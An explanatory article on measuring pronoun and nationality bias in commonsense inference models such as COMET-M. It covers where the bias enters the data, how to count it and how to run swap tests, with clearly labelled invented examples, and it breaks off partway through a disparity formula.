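# Pronoun and Nationality Bias in Commonsense Inference Models and in the Text They Help Generate

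## What commonsense inference models do and what their makers warned of

A commonsense inference model is a language model trained to fill in what a short description of an event leaves out: why somebody probably did it, what probably happened next, and how the people involved felt. From "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", it might infer that PersonX wanted to be nice and that PersonY will feel flattered. Human readers make such inferences constantly, mostly without noticing, but other software often can't, so developers have added these models to it. Ismayilzada and Bosselut (2022), whose paper *kogito* presents a toolkit for running such models, list uses in figurative language, sarcastic replies, story plots, text-based games and chatbots with a persona.

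The inferences are guesses, and a guess about why someone acted can depend on what kind of person they are. A model might infer one motive when the sentence uses "she" and another when it uses "he", or predict a worse outcome for a Cuban than for a Canadian. *COMET-M* (2023), which introduced one of these models, raised both possibilities but did not measure either. Whether the concern is more than a formality depends on what goes into such a model.

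### If-then inferences and ATOMIC

The unit of output is the if-then inference: if this event happens, then that probably holds. COMET, the family of models to which COMET-M belongs, learned many of its inferences from ATOMIC, a commonsense knowledge base (a stored collection of everyday statements). Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, gathered about 877,000 inferences around some 24,000 events. Each entry has three parts: an event, a relation and the inference itself. The relation works as a question about the event. Relations that begin with "x" concern PersonX, the one who acts, and those that begin with "o" concern everybody else. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, run a single event, "X gives Y gifts", through all nine of ATOMIC's relations:

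| Relation | The question it puts | Inference for "X gives Y gifts" |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did X do it? | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What did X have to do first? | buy the presents |
| xAttr | How do others see X? | generous |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | good about oneself |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | to hug Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | gets hugged |
| oReact | How does Y feel? | appreciated |
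| oWant | What does Y want to do next? | open the gift |
| oEffect | What happens to Y? | blushes |

Nothing in the right-hand column follows strictly from the event. X might be bribing Y. The entries record what people find likely, and some relations ask for more of a judgement than others: xNeed mostly concerns practicalities, while xAttr asks outright for a verdict on a person. (For "X steals a car", the verdict that Hwang and colleagues give is "evil".)

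To build the collection, Sap and colleagues started with verb phrases common in stories, books, Google's counts of word sequences and Wiktionary's list of idioms. They replaced words that referred to people with placeholders, so "PersonX buys PersonY coffee" stands for any person buying another person coffee. When a phrase involved several people, three workers decided which placeholders referred to the same person, since "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" lead to different inferences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote the inferences in their own words, with up to three workers per relation and up to four answers from each. Other workers checked a random subset of the answers and judged 86.2% valid. Inferences extracted from existing text would have given a skewed picture of ordinary life, because writers seldom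 state the obvious.

The placeholder removes the most direct way for a gender stereotype to enter the data, because a worker who reads "PersonX cries at work" sees no name and no "he" or "she". The worker may still picture a man or a woman, though, and some events suggest one or the other by themselves. The placeholder also doesn't cover places. Sap and colleagues mention a variable such as "CityX" only as something that future work could add.

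### How COMET turns the collection into a model

A stored collection is only useful for the events somebody thought to put in it. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, got around this by treating the problem as text generation. They began with GPT, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on a large amount of general text, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. Here the dataset was about 710,000 entries from ATOMIC. (They also trained a version on ConceptNet, an older knowledge base with more entries about objects and categories.)

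Each entry becomes one string of words: the event, then the relation, then the inference. During fine-tuning the model receives the first two parts and has to predict the third, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training minimises the quantity

L = −Σ log P(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over the tokens of the inference alone. In words, the adjustment makes the inference that a worker wrote more probable, given that event and that relation. Afterwards a user can type in an event that ATOMIC never contained, pick a relation, and let the model write the rest. When COMET gave only its single best guess, human judges accepted 77.5% of its inferences, against 86.2% for the entries that people had written.

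A good part of this ability comes from pretraining on general text rather than from the knowledge base. Bosselut and colleagues trained a second model with the same design but without pretraining, and the share of inferences that judges accepted fell from 56.5% to 49.5%. The judges rated ten candidates per question in this test, which lowers both figures. An example from the ConceptNet version shows the mechanism. Its training data mentioned mangoes only once, as something used for salsa. Asked what a mango is, the pretrained model answered "fruit", while the model without pretraining answered "spice", a reasonable guess from that one mention.

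As with "mango", the associations a model picked up about "she" or "Cuban" in pretraining could presumably remain available after fine-tuning, even if the knowledge base hardly uses those words. Hwang and colleagues partly support this view. They enlarged ATOMIC to 1.33 million entries and 23 relations, called the result ATOMIC 2020, and fine-tuned a different pretrained model, BART, on it. Judges accepted 84.5% of that model's inferences, compared with 73.0% for GPT-3, which had about 430 times as many parameters but saw only a few examples of the task. They suggest that fine-tuning may do less to teach a model new knowledge than to give it an "interface" for expressing what it already encodes. If so, a model fine-tuned on a knowledge base without pronouns may still have associations with them.

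Users don't have to write "PersonX". Bosselut and colleagues show COMET handling "Eric wants to see a movie" and "Tom asked Jessica if he could use her car" directly. The placeholder keeps names and pronouns from the people who write the training data, but not from the model once it is in use.

### Why COMET-M exists

The events in ATOMIC average 4.6 words, and each describes one thing happening. Ordinary sentences are usually more complicated. *COMET-M* gives the example of a headline about Stevie Wonder, who announced during a London concert that he would be having kidney surgery. The headline contains two events, the announcement and the surgery, and a human reader easily sees that only the announcement took place at the concert. Ordinary COMET treats the whole sentence as a single event and tends to mix the two up. If a user asks what happens next, "the audience is worried" would suit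 the announcement and "he rests in hospital" would suit the surgery, but the input doesn't indicate which event the user means.

COMET-M takes as input the full sentence, with a special marker on one target event, and a relation. Moving the marker from "announces" to the surgery should shift the inferences from the announcement to the surgery, even though the sentence stays the same. *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) contrasts this with ParaCOMET, an earlier relative that takes a whole narrative and generates inferences about one sentence in it. COMET-M's makers built it by further training the BART version of COMET on inferences that people wrote for sentences from news, dialogue, plot summaries and Reddit posts.

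COMET-M has six relations centred on events, such as what leads up to the target event and what results from it. Two of them, isBefore and isAfter, have the opposite meanings in ATOMIC 2020. There, "X runs out of steam" isBefore "X hits the showers", so the inference names the later event. In COMET-M, isBefore yields the earlier event. Anyone who gave both models the same label and compared their answers would be comparing causes with consequences.

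COMET-M's focus on events also affects where a bias would appear. A model with an xAttr relation can directly describe a person with an unflattering adjective. In COMET-M, the first place to look for bias would be the reasons and consequences it generates, where a stereotype is easier to miss.

### The warning

The COMET-M paper names three possible sources of bias in its ethics discussion. The training sentences contain the pronouns "he" and "she", which may influence the inferences. Sentences taken from the news contain country names, which may do the same. The underlying pretrained language models may also add biases of their own. The paper reports no measurements of these effects, so it does not establish whether they occur or how large they are.

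By 2023, papers on language models routinely carried a warning like this. Ismayilzada and Bosselut, for example, caution that their toolkit, *kogito*, could reflect harmful behaviour from both the language models and the knowledge graphs used to train them. COMET-M's warning, however, is tied to a particular design choice. ATOMIC had taken names and pronouns out of its events, but COMET-M needed real sentences, which brought them back, along with the countries that happened to be in the news. A worker who writes an inference for such a sentence can see whether it concerns a "she" and which country it is about.

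An earlier paper had also raised the concern about gender. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) used COMET to infer what stories imply about their male and female protagonists. The researchers removed gender from the text before giving it to COMET, and trained a separate classifier to check whether any explicit gender information had leaked through. They still acknowledged that COMET might introduce some gender bias itself, and left that question to future work.

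No one appears to have done the future work on COMET-M and published a measurement of its pronoun or nationality bias. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Commonsense or Stereotype*, an undated student project at the University of British Columbia in which Huo, Yu and colleagues test the two COMET models that Hwang and colleagues trained on ATOMIC 2020. They swap men's and women's names, not pronouns, and don't test nationality. Before COMET-M existed, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how the ConceptNet version of COMET portrays various groups, including nationalities. Both projects tested models closely related to COMET-M, but none of those models had been through the extra training on news and Reddit sentences that prompted the warning.

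### What a bias would look like

The invented sentence "The Canadian doctor left the country after she spoke at a conference" contains two events. A user can mark "left the country" as the target, ask a model for the reason, and then change one word of the sentence at a time. The answers below are also invented, not model output.

| Input | Reason generated for leaving |
|---|---|
| The Canadian doctor left the country after **she** spoke at a conference. | to be with her children |
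| The Canadian doctor left the country after **he** spoke at a conference. | to start a better job |
| The **Cuban** doctor left the country after she spoke at a conference. | to escape the government |

The first two rows differ only in the pronoun, but the motive changes from family to career, as we would expect from a pronoun bias. The first and third rows differ only in the nationality word (either a country's name or the word for its people), but an ordinary trip becomes an escape. One such result would prove little, since these models can produce odd answers for many reasons. The suspicion of bias becomes serious when the same shift appears across many sentences.

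Not every difference is a fault. A change from "her children" to "his children" would just be grammar, and some everyday knowledge does vary from place to place. *GD-COMET* (2023) gives the length of a wedding and what counts as breakfast as examples, and criticises COMET and its successors for assuming that commonsense is the same everywhere. The Cuban doctor is a harder case, because Cuban doctors may, on average, leave for different reasons than Canadian ones. That would still be a poor basis for stating this doctor's motive, when all we know from the sentence is that she spoke at a conference.

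The harm at issue is representational harm, which is done by how a group is portrayed. Mehrabi and colleagues adopt a definition in which it occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". Researchers usually contrast it with allocative harm, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes as concerning the distribution of resources or opportunities. Bank software that refuses someone a loan does allocative harm. A story generator that keeps sending its female characters home to the children does representational harm because it affects how readers see women, even though it doesn't refuse anyone anything.

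Stereotyping is one form of representational harm. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes it as output that reflects beliefs about the characteristics, attributes and behaviours of certain groups, and lists it alongside demeaning and erasing groups. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats the same three as things a system does with language, with effects that include entrenching harmful social hierarchies. Mehrabi and colleagues count favourable stereotypes such as "British people are brilliant" as a problem alongside unfavourable ones such as "lawyers are dishonest", because both assign a trait to every member of a group. They call the favourable kind favoritism and the unfavourable kind prejudice.

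To find such patterns in thousands of outputs, researchers need a measure that a program can score, and the two common choices are sentiment and regard. Sentiment is the overall tone of a text, which can be positive, negative or neutral. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, which uses the same three values but measures how the text makes a person or group look. A text can score positive on one and negative on the other. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad in tone but flattering to XYZ, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is cheerful in tone but unflattering to XYZ. Under the paper's guidelines for human raters, being murdered by a neighbour doesn't change regard for the victim, because it reveals nothing about the victim's character. Being fired lowers regard, but being laid off usually doesn't, because only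 being fired suggests that the person did something to deserve it.

The choice between measuring sentiment and measuring regard matters more for some kinds of sentence than for others. Sheng and colleagues found that human ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how people think of someone ("XYZ was known for") and 0.70 for sentences about jobs. Job descriptions tend to be neutrally worded, so the regard they convey depends on what society thinks of the job. For example, two sentiment programs scored "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

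Inferences from a commonsense model are mostly closer to the job descriptions, with a few plain words and few adjectives. Under those guidelines, "to escape the government" might well score as negative in sentiment but leave regard for the doctor about the same, whereas "to avoid arrest" would lower both. The pronoun pair is harder to assess because wanting to be with one's children and wanting a better job are both respectable. A classifier could easily give them the same score on either measure, even though the contrast between them is a very familiar gender stereotype.

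## Checking the source text and the inferences people wrote for it

Anyone following up COMET-M's warning can start with its data, which the researchers published with the model. The check has four steps: listing where the sentences came from, counting their pronouns and nationality words, seeing which kinds of event those words go with, and reading the inferences that people wrote. *COMET-M* covers the first step in detail but gives no counts by pronoun or country. The best evidence for the other steps comes from studies of similar text.

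### What the dataset contains

The researchers took 1,600 events from five existing collections.

| Collection | Kind of text | Events |
|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | news articles | 500 |
| SAMSum | one-line summaries of chat conversations | 400 |
| Webis TLDR | Reddit posts | 300 |
| DREAM | dialogues from a comprehension test | 200 |
| WikiPlots | plot summaries of books and films | 200 |

These sentences aren't typical, because the researchers took only the longest ones on the 50 most frequent topics from each collection. A country that comes up only in rarer topics would already be missing.

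Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote 35,418 inferences, about 22 per event. Two workers answered each set of questions, with at least two answers per relation. They had to be native English speakers from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. They could flag hateful or offensive content on the form, and the researchers excluded the flagged events. The researchers also read the answers and removed 2–3% of the inferences for being incomplete, irrelevant or offensive. This kind of filter can catch a slur but is unlikely to catch an inoffensive stereotype such as "to be with her children".

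Training used only 60% of the data (21,454 inferences about 919 events), and development and testing used the rest. Anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour should therefore count the training part separately.

Bias could enter COMET-M's data through journalists' choices of which people and countries to cover, writers' choices of how to describe them, and annotators' own assumptions. Rudinger's 2017 lecture *Bias in Text* similarly separates the possible biases of a dataset built on photographs into which photographs it includes, how people captioned them, and what other people inferred from the captions. A raw count of COMET-M's data combines all three sources, so it can't show whether better-balanced news would help, which it wouldn't if the stereotype came from the annotators.

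### Whom the news covers, and for what

The Global Media Monitoring Project has counted women in the news every five years since 1995. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the latest round, in which volunteers in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories from one day, 6 May 2025. Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print, radio and television news, and 28–29% on news websites. The 26% figure is only nine percentage points higher than in 1995.

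Women's share varied widely by topic. They were 9% of the people in stories about defence and internal security, 11% in stories about wars outside the Middle East, 36% in science and health, and 57% in stories about family relations. Ten per cent of the women appeared as victims, compared with 5% of the men, and women made up 73% of the people identified only as a homemaker or parent. In sentences drawn from such news, "she" would be rare for soldiers and common for parents even before annotators wrote any inferences.

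Some of this reflects the world, since most soldiers are men. But women were 25% of the legal professionals in the news, while the International Bar Association found in 2024 that they were 47% of lawyers in the 11 countries it studied. The comparison is rough because the two sets of countries differ, but the gap is wide. Macharia and colleagues also report that general indices of gender equality leave 65–75% of the variation between countries in news gender inequality unexplained. They state that this share of the inequality "cannot be explained by reality", but some of it could come from things those indices don't measure.

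Topic seems to matter more than region to women's share of quotes in the news. Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, grouped Canadian news articles from 2019 to 2024 by topic and by the region each article was about, then used a statistical model to cluster the groups. Women's average share of the quotes ranged from 19% to 31% across the clusters. It was relatively high for health and culture and low for conflict, business and the economy, whichever region the article was about. A pronoun count that ignores the type of event would not show most of this pattern.

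The differences between countries are much larger. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) divided the number of English-language news articles about conflict in 22 countries by the number of recorded conflict events. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Ukraine had the most articles, about 1.1 million, but only 4.2 per event because it had so many conflict events. Poland ranked among the most heavily covered countries despite having almost no conflict, because the press was writing about refugees from Ukraine.

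News coverage of disasters shows a similar tilt, although its size depends on what the coverage is compared with. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news about landslides with EM-DAT, an international disaster database. About 44% of countries in the Global North got more coverage than the database would predict, against 3% in the Global South. With a map of landslide hazard in place of the database, the figures were 31% and 13%. *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) cites an older estimate that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same American coverage.

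Adding newspapers from other countries might not help much. *The group-sphere model of international news flow* compares news sites from 11 countries, in 10 languages, over three years, and finds that the prominence of foreign countries follows a similar pattern in all of them.

Even perfectly balanced coverage would leave the problem of reporting bias, which means that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, trace this to the habit of mentioning only what seems out of the ordinary. Rudinger, following earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme, adds that people also report what they value, even when it is unsurprising, so an article about a forest fire gives the number of people killed but not the number of deer. The effect also varies by genre. News articles report on Cubans who defect, not on Cubans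 who go to work in the morning, so an annotator who sees only news sentences will read about defection far more often than about ordinary life.

### Counting pronouns and nationality words

The check needs to count the people who take part in the target event, using the words only to find them. A sentence may contain "she" three times for one woman, or contain "she" while the target event concerns her brother. Sentences also recur because COMET-M often uses one sentence for several target events, and its published splits contain 1,542 target events but only 1,060 sentences. In Reddit posts, people tell their own stories as "I", so a pronoun count would give no information about them.

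A search for nationality words needs to cover both the country and its people ("Cuba", "Cuban", "Cubans"). The matches then need checking by hand, because "Turkey" may mean the bird and "Polish" may mean shoe polish. It also helps to record whether the word describes a person, as it does in "a Cuban doctor" but not in "a flight over Cuba".

The next step is to sort the target events into types, such as work, crime or family, and calculate a rate for each pronoun. The counts below are invented.

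| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| Target events involving this pronoun | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, events about family | 40 | 25 |
| Rate | 10% | 25% |

A woman in this dataset is two and a half times as likely as a man to appear in a family event. Men still appear in more family events overall, 40 to 25, because the dataset has four times as many men. A model trained on these sentences could easily learn the stronger association between women and family events.

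The same reversal occurs in real data. In the Global Media Monitoring Project's figures for traditional media, about 260 of every 1,000 people in the news are women and 740 are men. If 10% of the women and 5% of the men are victims, there are 26 female victims and 37 male victims. Most of the victims are men, even though a woman in the news is twice as likely as a man to be a victim.

A rate can also be misleading if the women and men come from different sources. If most of the women come from chat summaries, in which people arrange family visits, and most of the men come from news reports, the 25% might reflect how people use chat apps. Calculating the rate within each collection addresses this, but leaves smaller numbers in every cell.

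Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, offer a method that would suit COMET-M's data. They used a program to find the events in Wikipedia pages about celebrities and then calculated an odds ratio for each event:

OR(e) = [m(e) / (M − m(e))] ÷ [f(e) / (F − f(e))]

m(e) is the number of times event e occurs in the text about men, and M is the total number of events in that text; f(e) and F are the same for women. A value above 1 means that the event is proportionally more common in the text about men, and a value below 1 means that it is proportionally more common in the text about women. For the invented table, the value is (40/360) ÷ (25/75), or about 0.33.

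Sun and Peng also checked whether the program that detects the events works less well for one gender, which could look like a bias in the text. They put 50 women's names and 50 men's names into the same sentences and measured how often the program still found the event. For most events, the two results differed by no more than five percentage points, and Sun and Peng corrected the counts for the rest.

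### How people describe others online

Sun and Peng's results are also some of the clearest evidence that people write about women and men differently when the facts are the same. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930. The elopement was listed under "Career" in her Wikipedia article and under "Personal Life" in his. More broadly, in the career sections of articles about writers, the events most strongly associated with women included divorce, marriage and wedding, while those for men included election, protest and shoot.

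A source text can use "he" and "she" equally often and still describe men and women differently. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) reports that the encyclopedia covers notable women about as well as notable men, but that its articles about women focus disproportionately on marriage and divorce. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports that words related to sex are more frequent in women's biographies, while words related to thinking are more prominent in men's.

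How far this carries over to COMET-M's 300 Reddit events is uncertain. Wikipedia's volunteers write about celebrities in the third person and take much of their material from the news, so their habits may partly come from journalists. Reddit users write more about themselves and people they know. They might stereotype less because they have met the person they are describing, or more because no editor will object. Counting event types by gender in those 300 events would give a first indication, but someone would first have to identify the gender of each "I" where the post reveals it.

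### What annotators assume

Annotators can add a stereotype to a sentence that contains none. The best evidence comes from a dataset called SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for a new caption that was definitely true, might be true or was definitely false. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for words that workers tended to add when the original caption mentioned a particular group. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

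PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂)) ]

Here w₁ is a word in the original caption, such as "women", and w₂ is a word in the worker's sentence. The value is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and it rises as they occur together more often than that. Very rare words can get a high score by chance, so the researchers left out pairs that occurred fewer than five times and tested the top pairs for statistical significance.

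Workers wrote "gossip", "husbands" and "actresses" for captions about women, and "supervisors", "engineers" and "thieves" for captions about men. Some workers wrote openly prejudiced sentences. Given a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one wrote "The Muslims are terrorists." The gender stereotypes looked strongest in the sentences that only had to be possibly true. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this looser instruction may encourage stereotyping, because a worker with no facts to go on relies on what seems typical of such people.

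COMET-M's instructions resemble the loose kind, because they asked workers what "typically" happens before and after an event and what "can" cause it. Nearly all the answers therefore draw on the worker's own beliefs about the world. In one published example, the narrator was trimming a bush and is identified only as "I". Asked what happens before the trimming, an annotator wrote "He finds the tools", although other answers about the same event say "the person". One "he" proves nothing about the dataset. A simple test would be to count which pronouns annotators supplied for each activity, using every sentence that gives no clue to gender.

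Rudinger and colleagues found weaker stereotypes for race, ethnicity and nationality than for gender, although workers did link Asians with food. They caution that the data may have been too sparse. Workers who had to write something false also often swapped one nationality for another, which filled the lists with the names of other groups and may have crowded out more revealing entries.

COMET-M's annotators were native speakers from five English-speaking countries, so probably few of them knew Cuba or Myanmar first-hand. What they wrote about a Cuban's motives probably came largely from the coverage described above. Beliefs can also make annotators disagree about what counts as a fact. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which crowd workers disagreed about whether Catalonia is part of Spain. The researcher who ran it recommended asking contributors for evidence and recording their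 backgrounds. The COMET-M team collected no personal information about its workers. This protected their privacy, but it also makes it impossible to check whether, for example, Americans and Australians wrote different things about the same country.

When it comes to reading the inferences, the fairest comparison holds the type of event and the relation constant: all the reasons given for leaving a job, for instance, first for women and then for men. Readers should judge them with the pronouns hidden, or their own expectations will colour the result. It is also worth sorting the inferences by worker. A few prolific people can write a large part of such a dataset, and one person's fixed idea may look like a general pattern. (Some newer commonsense datasets use inferences that a language model wrote, in which case the model's assumptions take the annotators' place.)

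### Why 500 news events are too few for most countries

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of the 500 news events involve Cubans, and that annotators inferred in three of those ten that somebody would flee or go to prison. The rate is 30%, but with ten events the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit the data, runs from 11% to 60%. Cubans might fare better than average in this dataset or far worse.

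Comparing two countries takes more data still. To tell a true rate of 30% from one of 40%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350

events for each country. A single pair of countries would use up more than the whole news collection. A difference as large as 30% against 60% needs only about 40 events per country, but even if every news event involved exactly one country, 500 events would stretch to twelve countries at most. Given how unevenly the press covers the world, the real number is probably much smaller.

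The 35,418 inferences don't solve this, because inferences about the same event aren't independent. Ten events about Cubans come with about 220 inferences, written by a few workers per event. Statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of inferences by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inferences per event and ρ is the correlation between inferences about the same event. With 22 inferences per event and a correlation of 0.3 (a guess), the 220 inferences carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The events may also overlap. ECB+ exists for research on recognising when different passages refer to the same event, so several of the 500 mentions could come from one news story.

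Larger studies have run into the same limit. Rudinger and colleagues had 570,000 sentence pairs and still suspected that sparse data had hidden some stereotypes. Sun and Peng left artists and musicians out of their results on personal life, where they had only 18 male artists and 21 female musicians.

Differences by pronoun should be easier to detect, because pronouns divide the data into two large groups instead of dozens of small ones. If each news event had one main person and women were 26% of them, there would be about 130 women and 370 men, enough to detect a difference of roughly 13 percentage points around a rate of 30%. Adding the other four collections would make smaller differences detectable, but splitting the events by type would make them harder to detect.

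For nationality, researchers could group countries into regions, but this can hide the differences they are looking for. In Nemkova's data, the Middle East and North Africa include both Israel, which had the most coverage per event, and Yemen, which had among the least. Testing the trained model avoids the shortage of examples, since testers can write as many sentences about Cubans as they need.

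## How to test a model by changing the pronoun or the nationality

The usual way to test a trained model for pronoun or nationality bias is a swap test. The tester changes only the word that identifies the group ("she" to "he", or "Cuban" to "Canadian") and compares the model's inferences for the two versions. A difference that recurs across many sentences probably comes from that word.

The tester has to choose events, insert the group words, pick relations, generate several inferences for each sentence, score them, compare the groups and check whether chance could explain any difference. In *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks* (2021), Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues took most of these steps with the ATOMIC version of COMET and two models trained for logical inference, using 71 terms for social groups, including 14 nationalities.

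### Choosing the events

Sotnikova and colleagues wrote 102 short situations of two kinds. Some were everyday activities with no obvious link to a stereotype, such as "PersonX holds a cup". They called the others triggers. One trigger, "PersonX is holding a knife", is neutral in itself, but the person might be cooking, attacking somebody or fending off an attack, and a model's inference may depend on who the person is.

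Everyday events make the result easier to interpret. If a model infers something unpleasant about a Cuban who is holding a cup, holding the cup can't explain the inference. But most inferences will be about drinking, and the tester may need many events to find anything. Trigger events make a bias more likely to appear, but they exaggerate how often it would appear in ordinary use. It makes sense to use both kinds of event and report the results separately.

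The sentences should also resemble what the model normally receives. Sotnikova and colleagues used simple templates to keep out other influences, but they concede that the resulting sentences can sound unnatural. This is a bigger problem for COMET-M, whose training sentences are long and contain several events.

A tester can also swap words in real sentences. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) used a program to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets and replace them with common names from other countries. For COMET-M, a tester could use the sentences held back from training. Some swaps will produce nonsense, such as changing "the Cuban president" to "the Canadian president", because Canada has no president.

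Even a sensible swap can itself affect a model's output. In the tweet study, a sentiment classifier gave more negative labels after the swap whichever country the new names came from, including the United Kingdom. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect this happened because the altered tweets were slightly unnatural. A fair test therefore compares two altered versions with each other rather than an altered sentence with the original.

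### Choosing the group word

Changing the pronoun is the most direct way to test the COMET-M warning about "he" and "she", and pronouns are short and common. Names also read naturally, but they suggest age, class and ethnicity as well. Sharma, Dey and Sinha (*Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, 2021) left out sentences with names because the names themselves affected their models' predictions.

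A noun phrase such as "a Cuban person" states the group explicitly and works for almost any group, but people seldom write that way. Rare phrases can lead to poor inferences even without prejudice. Across the three models that Sotnikova and colleagues tested, 4.8% of the inferences about "a cis woman" were unusable, compared with none for "a woman". They suggest that "cis woman" may hardly occur in the training data. For nationality, "a Cuban doctor" is probably better than "a Cuban person", as long as the test uses the same job for every nationality.

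Swapping pronouns automatically can introduce grammatical errors. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I didn't respond to her", but to "his" in "Alex left her computer on" (both examples adapted from *Do language models practice what they preach?*, 2024). A program that always turns "her" into "his" will produce "I didn't respond to his", and any odd inference may then be due to the grammatical error. Writing the sentences with "he" first is safer, because "him" always becomes "her", and "his" does too except in sentences like "the idea was his", which need "hers".

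The form of a pronoun can affect bias even when the grammar is right. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) tested systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and found that bias could differ between "him" and "his", not only between "he" and "she". The older test set they revised had 89 templates with subject pronouns such as "he" and only 4 with object pronouns such as "him", so it could hardly have shown this difference.

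Singular "they" also complicates these tests. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) distinguishes "they" used for a group, for anyone of a certain kind ("any expert worth their salt"), and for one specific person. If a model takes "They left the meeting early" to mean several people, its inferences may differ from those for "she" because of the number of people, not their gender.

Gautam and colleagues had to rework sentences like one about an advisor and a student discussing "their future", because "their" could refer to both people. They also had to change 17% of the older templates, mostly because "he was" becomes "they were". They solved this by using past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) adds the useful rule that "they" should be swapped in only where the text already makes clear that the pronoun refers to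 one person.

Nationality words can be ambiguous too. Sotnikova and colleagues note that "Indian" can also mean Native American, so a stereotype about "an Indian person" might concern either group. "A person from India" would avoid this, provided the other nationalities are phrased the same way.

The words can also distort the scores. Some of the statements that Mehrabi and colleagues counted as negative towards "british", including "actual bodily harm" and "accident and emergency", look like dictionary entries for British English. Such entries don't reflect how people see the British, and reading a sample by hand would probably catch most of them.

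### Choosing relations and generating inferences

Sotnikova and colleagues used three of ATOMIC's relations: xAttr (how others see the person), xWant (what the person wants next) and xEffect (what happens to the person). Stereotypes can easily appear in these inferences. Relations about other people need to be analyzed separately, because "PersonY is angry" has a negative tone but doesn't describe PersonX. With COMET-M, the tester would use its event relations and keep the pronoun or nationality marker on the same target event in both versions.

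The model can produce its inferences in two main ways. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers, extends them word by word, and returns the complete answers that rank highest. Sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which may be adjusted first.

Mehrabi and colleagues took the top ten beam-search answers for each of 34 relations in the ConceptNet version of COMET, about 112,000 statements in total. Top-ranked answers are repeatable, and they are the right ones to test if an application uses only those. But they often include near-duplicates, such as "happy" and "to be happy", and a tiny difference in probability can change the answer completely. Sampling better shows the range of what a model may generate, but the results depend on the sampling settings.

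Measured bias can depend heavily on how many candidate words a model can draw from. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied this number while generating text with GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. The share of texts about Asian people that showed negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. At one setting, the results changed from favouring Christians to favouring Muslims.

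In the same study, raising the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, increased negative regard from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap more than halved because negative regard rose more for women, so reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement.

The number of answers counted also affects the result. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, sampled 20 GPT-2 continuations for each prompt. Continuations about Hispanic and Latino Americans scored 1.32 times as high for toxicity as those about European Americans when only the most toxic of the 20 counted, but the ratio fell to 1.05 when the ten most toxic counted. The tester should therefore fix the number of answers and the settings before seeing any results, ideally matching them to how people use the model.

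### Turning inferences into scores

Mehrabi and colleagues define an overgeneralization score for each group. A classifier labels every statement about the group positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the percentage with a given label:

O⁻(t) = (|S_t⁻| / |S_t|) × 100

O⁺(t) = (|S_t⁺| / |S_t|) × 100

Here t is the group, |S_t| is the number of statements about it, and |S_t⁻| and |S_t⁺| are the numbers of those statements that the classifier labels negative and positive. The first score measures prejudice and the second measures favouritism.

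The following reasons and sentiment labels are invented. The event is leaving a meeting early.

| "He left the meeting early" | Label | "She left the meeting early" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| to catch a flight | neutral | to pick up the children | neutral |
| to celebrate a great deal | positive | to help a friend | positive |
| because he was bored | negative | because she was upset | negative |
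| to go to the gym | neutral | because she felt ill | negative |
| to call a client | neutral | to go home | neutral |

One of the five reasons for "he" is negative, so O⁻(he) is 20%. Two of the five for "she" are negative, so O⁻(she) is 40%. Both pronouns have an O⁺ of 20%.

Disparity measures how far the scores vary between groups, using the variance:

D = (1/m) Σ (O(t_j) − Ō)²

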